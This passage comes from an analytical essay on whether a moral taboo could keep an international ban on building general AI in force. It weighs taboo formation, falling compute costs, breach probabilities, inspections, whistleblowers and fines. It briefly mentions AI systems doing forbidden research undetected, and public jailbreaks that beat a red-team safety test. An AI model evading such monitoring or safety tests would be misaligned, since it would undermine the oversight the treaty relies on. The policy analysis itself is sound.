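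A treaty could make this kind of restraint visible. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, governments would have 120 days to list every large cluster of AI chips and move it into a declared facility, and would then update the list at least every 90 days. Ten years of compliance would produce some forty rounds of declarations, and inspectors could confirm that nobody had trained a model above the limit. Governments might come to take compliance for granted, as March and Olsen suggest they do with arrangements that first served their interests. But presidents refrained from using the bomb for years before they accepted any legal limit on its use, whereas a treaty on general AI would have to begin without an established habit of restraint to support it.

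### How much time there is

Prohibitions have taken anything from months to generations to form.

| Prohibition | Starting point | Later stage | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, 1945 | American leaders hardly consider it in the Gulf War, 1991 | About 45 years |
| Chemical weapons | Hague declaration, 1899 | Convention bans possession, 1993 | 94 years |
| Cloning humans | Birth of Dolly announced, 1997 | UNESCO declaration, 1997 | Under a year |
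| Mirror life | Scientists' warning, December 2024 | United States bans federal funding, July 2026 | 19 months |

Prohibitions formed quickly when few people wanted to do what was prohibited, and slowly when they covered weapons that governments valued. General AI belongs in the second group. Some of the change in attitudes can still come early. Even with nuclear weapons, polls found within about ten years that most Americans opposed first use. News also spreads faster now than in the 1950s, although arguments against a taboo spread just as fast.

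A taboo that took ten years to form might still come too late. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues cited forecasters whose middle estimates for AI that can automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033, and some forecasters now expect it sooner. Miotti adds that within a few years the hardware needed for superintelligence may become too small to monitor, which would make a ban unenforceable even if most people wanted one.

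A treaty could give moral attitudes time to change, but only if its restrictions on research worked very well. Suppose a taboo took twenty years to form. To keep developers from matching today's 10²⁴-FLOP models under the 10²² limit during that time, the restrictions would have to hold efficiency gains to about 26 percent a year. Efficiency has recently tripled each year, a gain of 200 percent. Scher and colleagues think such a slowdown is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. Governments would have to watch them closely for two decades.

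The argument about time also risks becoming circular, because a taboo would make governments more willing to sign a treaty, and the treaty would provide the years in which a taboo could grow. Both governments could instead sign out of fear, because they thought a race would probably end badly for them, and moral conviction could follow later. The ban would then depend entirely on the governments' self-interest in its early years.

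## Whether such a taboo would hold as the gains from building grow

If a taboo on building general AI did form, and most governments, companies and researchers hardly considered breaking it, they would probably still give up more each year by obeying it. The nuclear taboo has had to survive fairly slow changes, such as gains in weapon accuracy, whereas AI becomes noticeably more capable and cheaper within months.

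### A larger prize and a cheaper violation

Recent results make the gains from building general AI easier to believe in. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI plays a growing role in mathematics publications and that OpenAI's spending on AI for its own programming has risen sharply. OpenAI would probably not spend so much more on these tools unless its staff found them useful.

Companies are also investing far more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But when Epoch AI tried the best models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for employees. Much of the gain from general AI is still a forecast, but a forecast is enough to tempt a government. Roussel and colleagues find that states are more inclined to race when they are confident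 that superintelligence is possible.

As the gains from building general AI grow, those who could already build it have more reason to break a taboo, and as the cost falls, more people could build it. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for a model to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another model did it for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to less than fivefold a year two years later. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only about threefold on another.

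These costs are for running a model, not training one, so they do not show that breaking a training ban becomes 13 times cheaper each year. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so each fall in running costs raises R, the payoff from mutual restraint, and gives governments more reason to comply.

The cost of violating the taboo depends more on how much computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found this amount falls by a factor of two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses one method that gives a median factor of about ten, but the individual estimates range from two to 400, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

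Even the lower estimates matter over several years. If the computing power needed for a forbidden project falls threefold a year and chip prices stay the same, a project that costs $10 billion today will cost about $41 million in five years. At tenfold a year, it will cost $100,000. If restrictions on research held the improvement to 26 percent a year, the rate that would keep the draft's limits useful for two decades, the project would still cost over $3 billion. Those restrictions largely determine whether a taboo has to restrain a few governments or thousands of small groups.

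A leader who expected superintelligence to kill them would not be tempted to build it, however large the gains. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who understood the danger would see building superintelligence as suicide. It concedes that a state might gamble if it believed it had a 95 percent chance of gaining wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Each impressive AI result that comes without a disaster probably makes those odds look more plausible.

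Fear of a catastrophe can also fail to deter countries from building. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe harms every player no matter who causes it, so the harm does not affect each player's decision about when to act. This holds only if the others are racing too. When everyone else is keeping a ban, a country that builds creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Fear can therefore help sustain a ban that countries trust, but it may stop helping once they suspect that somebody is cheating.

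### Small steps

A prohibition can fail without anyone visibly breaking it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and finds no clear point of no return in any of them. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a system what it will be able to do.

Much of the research that would weaken a ban also happens on a small scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that developers had worked out around half of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 of these chips outside a monitored facility. The treaty restricts the research itself, but inspectors who looked only for large clusters would miss work done on so few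 chips.

The need for scale could help such a taboo hold. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments are easier to detect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help most in large training runs. A violator with only a few chips would gain much less from those changes.

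A taboo could also cover every attempt to make general systems more capable, however small the step. Like "no nuclear weapons", such a rule would avoid arguments about how much is too much. But it would be harder to apply, because a method that makes a translation program cheaper to train may do the same for a forbidden system, and the programmer may intend only to improve the translation program.

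### Permitted systems that grow more general

Most proposals for a ban allow systems built for a narrow purpose. Once inspectors approve a medical system, for example, doctors will want it to read research papers, then to plan experiments, then to write the software that analyzes the results. Each addition helps patients, but together they produce something close to a general scientist. Barnett points out that developers can also make some models more capable without new training, by letting them run for longer.

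Inspectors could respond by checking what a system can do instead of relying on its stated purpose. Scher's 28 possible ways to verify a ban on research include tests for unexplained gains in ability and reviews of training data. A regulator could license a system for certain abilities and withdraw the license if it developed others. This is probably the best safeguard against gradual expansion, because it works even when nobody intends to cheat.

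Its weakness is that a test finds a new ability only after the system has acquired it. According to Barnett, a developer has no way to prove that it has deleted every copy of a trained model, and a model that took 10,000 chips or more to train may run on a few. Hospitals may also depend on the system by then. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Regulators would have to withdraw the license before a system became dangerous, when its benefits were obvious and the harm was still hypothetical.

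### Many private builders

Only a few leaders can order a nuclear strike, and their advisers can remind them of the taboo. A ban on general AI would have to restrain company founders, investors, university researchers and perhaps hobbyists, many of whom answer to nobody. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models overall by a year or less. Running a model is much easier than building one, but an open model gives small groups a strong starting point. Chips spread too, and Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of them to China through Malaysia.

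But few of these people could make much progress alone, and a profession can discipline its members. Scher expects that a legal ban would also stigmatize the forbidden research, and that effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

The difference between 1 and 10 percent is larger than it looks. Suppose efficiency would otherwise triple each year. If progress were proportional to effort, a tenth of the effort would produce gains of about 12 percent a year, well below the 26 percent that the draft's limits could allow for. But research often has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that the pace of AI research rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. If the same relationship holds for effort, a tenth of the effort yields nearly a third of the progress, and developers could match today's 10²⁴-FLOP models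 with 10²² FLOP after about 13 years. With 1 percent of the effort, they would need more than 40 years.

Both calculations assume that people do the research. Scher thinks AI systems may do most of it by the time a treaty takes effect, and such systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. A taboo restrains people by making them ashamed or afraid of disgrace, but a single researcher who felt neither could put many copies of an AI to work on the research.

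### The moral case for building

Some people would break the prohibition because they thought it was right. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and campaigns against building superintelligence, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that many of those trying to build it had written about its benefits for humanity long before they were rich. Barnett adds that companies choose leaders who believe in these benefits, and that such leaders will lobby against restraint. Sincere believers may be harder to deter than people who only want money, because they may accept disgrace to do what they think is good.

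Suppose general AI would save 10 million lives a year, and a ban delayed it by 20 years. The delay would lead to 200 million deaths, the same as the expected deaths from a 2.5 percent chance of killing eight billion people. If waiting removed the danger, someone making this calculation would prefer to wait only if they put the danger above 2.5 percent. Opinions about the danger differ too widely for the calculation to settle much, but people who are making it have already stopped treating the act as unthinkable. In Tetlock and colleagues' experiments, participants admired long deliberation when there were lives on both sides, so a builder who agonized over the choice might even win sympathy.

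Defenders of a ban can reply that medicine already accepts a limit of this kind. Doctors may not experiment on people without their consent, even if the results would save many others, and most doctors don't base this rule on weighing harms against benefits. Building general AI would expose everyone to a risk that few have accepted. The comparison is a good one, although medical researchers can usually get their results another way. The ban would therefore be easier to defend if permitted AI kept producing treatments. If it stopped, patients and their families would become the taboo's most persuasive opponents.

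### When one breach is enough

A taboo does not have to restrain everybody if the world can recover from a violation. If the first successful breach is fatal, or gives somebody permanent control, then the ban has to hold every time. Suppose n actors are able to build general AI, and each has an independent chance p of breaking the ban in any year. The chance of y years without a breach is

(1−p)ⁿʸ.

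| Capable actors | Chance that each breaks the ban in a year | Chance of no breach in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 67% |
| 10 | 1% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 98% |

If each of ten capable actors has a 1 percent chance of breaking the ban each year, the ban will probably fail within 20 years, even though each actor would on average keep it for a century. Cutting each actor's yearly chance to 0.1 percent raises the chance that the ban lasts 20 years to 82 percent, but the gain disappears if building becomes so cheap that 100 actors can do it instead of ten. For the ban to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 20 years with ten actors, each actor's yearly chance of breaking it must be about 0.05 percent or less.

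Nobody has measured these probabilities. For a rough comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes a 5 percent chance per year of a covert attempt to build nuclear weapons, and calls this conservative. But an attempt can fail, and only successful breaches count here.

Much also depends on the assumption that each actor's chance of breaking the ban is constant and independent of the others'. That chance would probably rise as the gains from building grew. If ten actors each started at 0.1 percent a year and the figure doubled every four years, the chance of no breach in 20 years would be 29 percent instead of 82. Shared causes would make the ban more likely to last. If a war or a scientific breakthrough tempted all ten at the same moments, their breaches would fall in the same years, leaving more years with none. In the extreme case, ten actors with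 a 1 percent annual chance would behave like one, and the ban would have an 82 percent chance of lasting 20 years.

If inspectors stop nine attempted breaches out of ten, a 1 percent chance of an attempt becomes a 0.1 percent chance of success. That helps as much as enough added reluctance to make attempts ten times less likely. But stopping most attempts takes far more monitoring than deterring them. In Gan's example, the cheapest monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable would still let 68 percent of secret breakouts succeed. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for. Either level would deter a rational cheat, so the extra monitoring is meant to stop one who is reckless or who thinks the prize is larger than everyone else does.

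The most debatable assumption is that one breach is fatal. A training run slightly above the limit would probably produce nothing dangerous. Gan also finds that a follower who secretly overtook a paused leader might still reach the most advanced level second, which would be reassuring if the main fear were a rival's dominance but of little comfort if the system itself were the danger.

If ten actors each had a 1 percent chance per year of breaking a taboo, they would commit two breaches in 20 years on average. The ban on chemical weapons has survived a record like that because governments could repair it. A taboo that is very good by that standard could still be hopeless for general AI, where governments might not be able to repair the ban after a breach.

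Barnett also sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. Company lobbying, weak enforcement and refusal to accept inspections are reversible. Continued progress in training efficiency, and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, are almost impossible to undo. A change in moral attitudes would act mainly on the reversible, political problems. If it came late, governments might want to stop but no longer be able to. And if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, limits on computing power would be useless, and the taboo would have to hold among millions of people with little help from inspectors.

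Barnett works at the institute that drafted the treaty, so his recommendation to act early is no surprise. But his proposals, such as tracking where chips go and keeping their production concentrated, would help even a government undecided about a ban.

### Stigma, inspectors and fines

Stigma and inspection can make each other more effective. If researchers despise secret AI projects, fewer will join one, and those who discover one are more likely to report it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that at least 87 percent of the whistleblowers they studied had moral reasons, while 27 percent had financial ones. Most suffered retaliation, and a scientist inside a secret military laboratory would risk much more than a career. The cases came from lists of well-known whistleblowers, so they offer little evidence about people who kept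 silent, and nearly three-quarters were in the United States.

Whistleblowers' reports may also come too late. In the cases where continuing wrongdoing had a known end, it typically lasted about three years. Gan's example stops working once a cheat can catch up in less than seven months. So whistleblowers would be more useful against a slow program, such as the Soviet biological one, than against a quick breakout by a team that already had the chips.

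Inspections in turn help the taboo by showing parties that comply that others do too. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, a study of parents who collect their children late, observe that people keep such a norm partly because they believe others do. If they learn that others break it and go unpunished, they may break it too. A government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a stronger reason than a parent to break the taboo, since it would fear for its own safety.

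But penalties can backfire. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centers began to fine parents who came more than ten minutes late 10 shekels per child, then less than three dollars. Late pickups at these centers rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16, and did not fall again when the centers dropped the fine. There was no similar rise at the four centers that never had a fine.

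One explanation is that the fine turned an obligation into a service that parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents had feared some unspecified punishment, then learned that a small fine was the worst that could happen. Either effect could weaken a ban on general AI. A company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing might treat a $50 million fine for an illegal training run as a fee. Selling permits for extra computing power would carry the same risk, because it would suggest that the forbidden act was acceptable for anyone who could pay.

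The effect is far from universal. In the French town that Deschamps and Pénin studied, late pickups fell by nearly 40 percent, from about 159 a month to 96, after the town introduced fines. It had consulted parents and explained the burden on staff. The fine grew with the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children as a last resort. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) surveyed people online about a version of the Haifa situation and found that fines reduced the lateness respondents expected. They saw no sign of the predicted change in moral attitudes, although respondents were imagining a fine rather than paying one.

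Together, these studies support penalties such as prison or the closure of a company, which express condemnation and are too severe to be mistaken for the price of breaking the rule. The risk that penalties will displace moral motives is also greater among scientists than between rival governments, which have less trust to lose.

Rewards for informers raise a similar worry, since someone who would report a secret project out of conscience might dislike being paid for it. Beri and Baker still recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, and they cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who could expect 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. Even these whistleblowers gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Money might simply let people with a conscience risk their jobs.

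If ten actors each had a 1 percent chance per year of breaching the ban, and stigma cut attempts by 90 percent while inspectors stopped 90 percent of the rest, the chance of no successful breach in 20 years would be 98 percent. This calculation wrongly treats the two safeguards as independent. A government that came to see the ban as a trick by its rival would probably lose its moral objection and expel the inspectors at about the same time.

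### A taboo that nobody can lift

The features that would make a taboo hold as the gains from building grow could also make it hold against good evidence. If researchers found a reliable way to keep a superintelligent system safe, people who had learned never to consider building one might refuse to look at the proof, and they would distrust anyone who offered it. The United States probably lost little when it gave up industrial nuclear explosions, partly to keep the world from getting used to nuclear detonations. Giving up general AI after it had become safe could lead to a great many deaths that it would have prevented.

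Gan's model shows how the value of further waiting might shrink. In its illustrative scenario, a race leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A joint one-year pause, with safety research continuing, cuts this to 27 percent, two years to 7 percent, three to 2.3 percent and four to 1.5 percent. The fourth year removes less than one percentage point of risk, and a taboo that lasted for decades would keep holding back the gains from building while reducing the risk very little further. But these figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's program. Without that assumption, the risk after a two-year pause is still 79 percent. Honest experts could easily disagree about whether it was time to restart.

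Existing treaties offer little guidance on when to end a restraint. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. He warns that some actors might work to keep limits on AI after it had become safe, and might even cause incidents to make it look dangerous. For instance, a company that profited from permitted older models would have a motive to do so.

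Any safety test will leave room for dispute. Finke describes how testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council of experts could judge the evidence as a whole, but governments might disagree with its view of the risks and resent having to obey it.

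Finke recommends that the limits last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long it took to build the fastest-built large AI data center.

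This plan answers the worry about a permanent ban, but it would make a taboo much less likely to form. Five years is short compared with the decades that the nuclear taboo took, and companies that expected the limits to end would prepare to resume, as Finke acknowledges. A government that wanted to build could give notice instead of cheating. A taboo is supposed to keep leaders from weighing the case for building, but this plan would require them to weigh it at every renewal.

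Supporters of a ban might do better to condemn building general AI without the world's consent, instead of building it at all. Governments could then lift the ban together without violating the moral rule behind it. People already make a similar distinction with surgery. They condemn cutting someone open unless the patient has agreed and the surgeon is qualified, and this exception does not make them more tolerant of stabbing. But it is unclear who could consent for the world in the way a patient consents for himself. If the United States and China approved a joint project, other countries might see it as the very act they had learned to condemn. As the gains from building grew, a government eager to build could also put pressure on whoever gives the consent, which would be a more respectable option than cheating.
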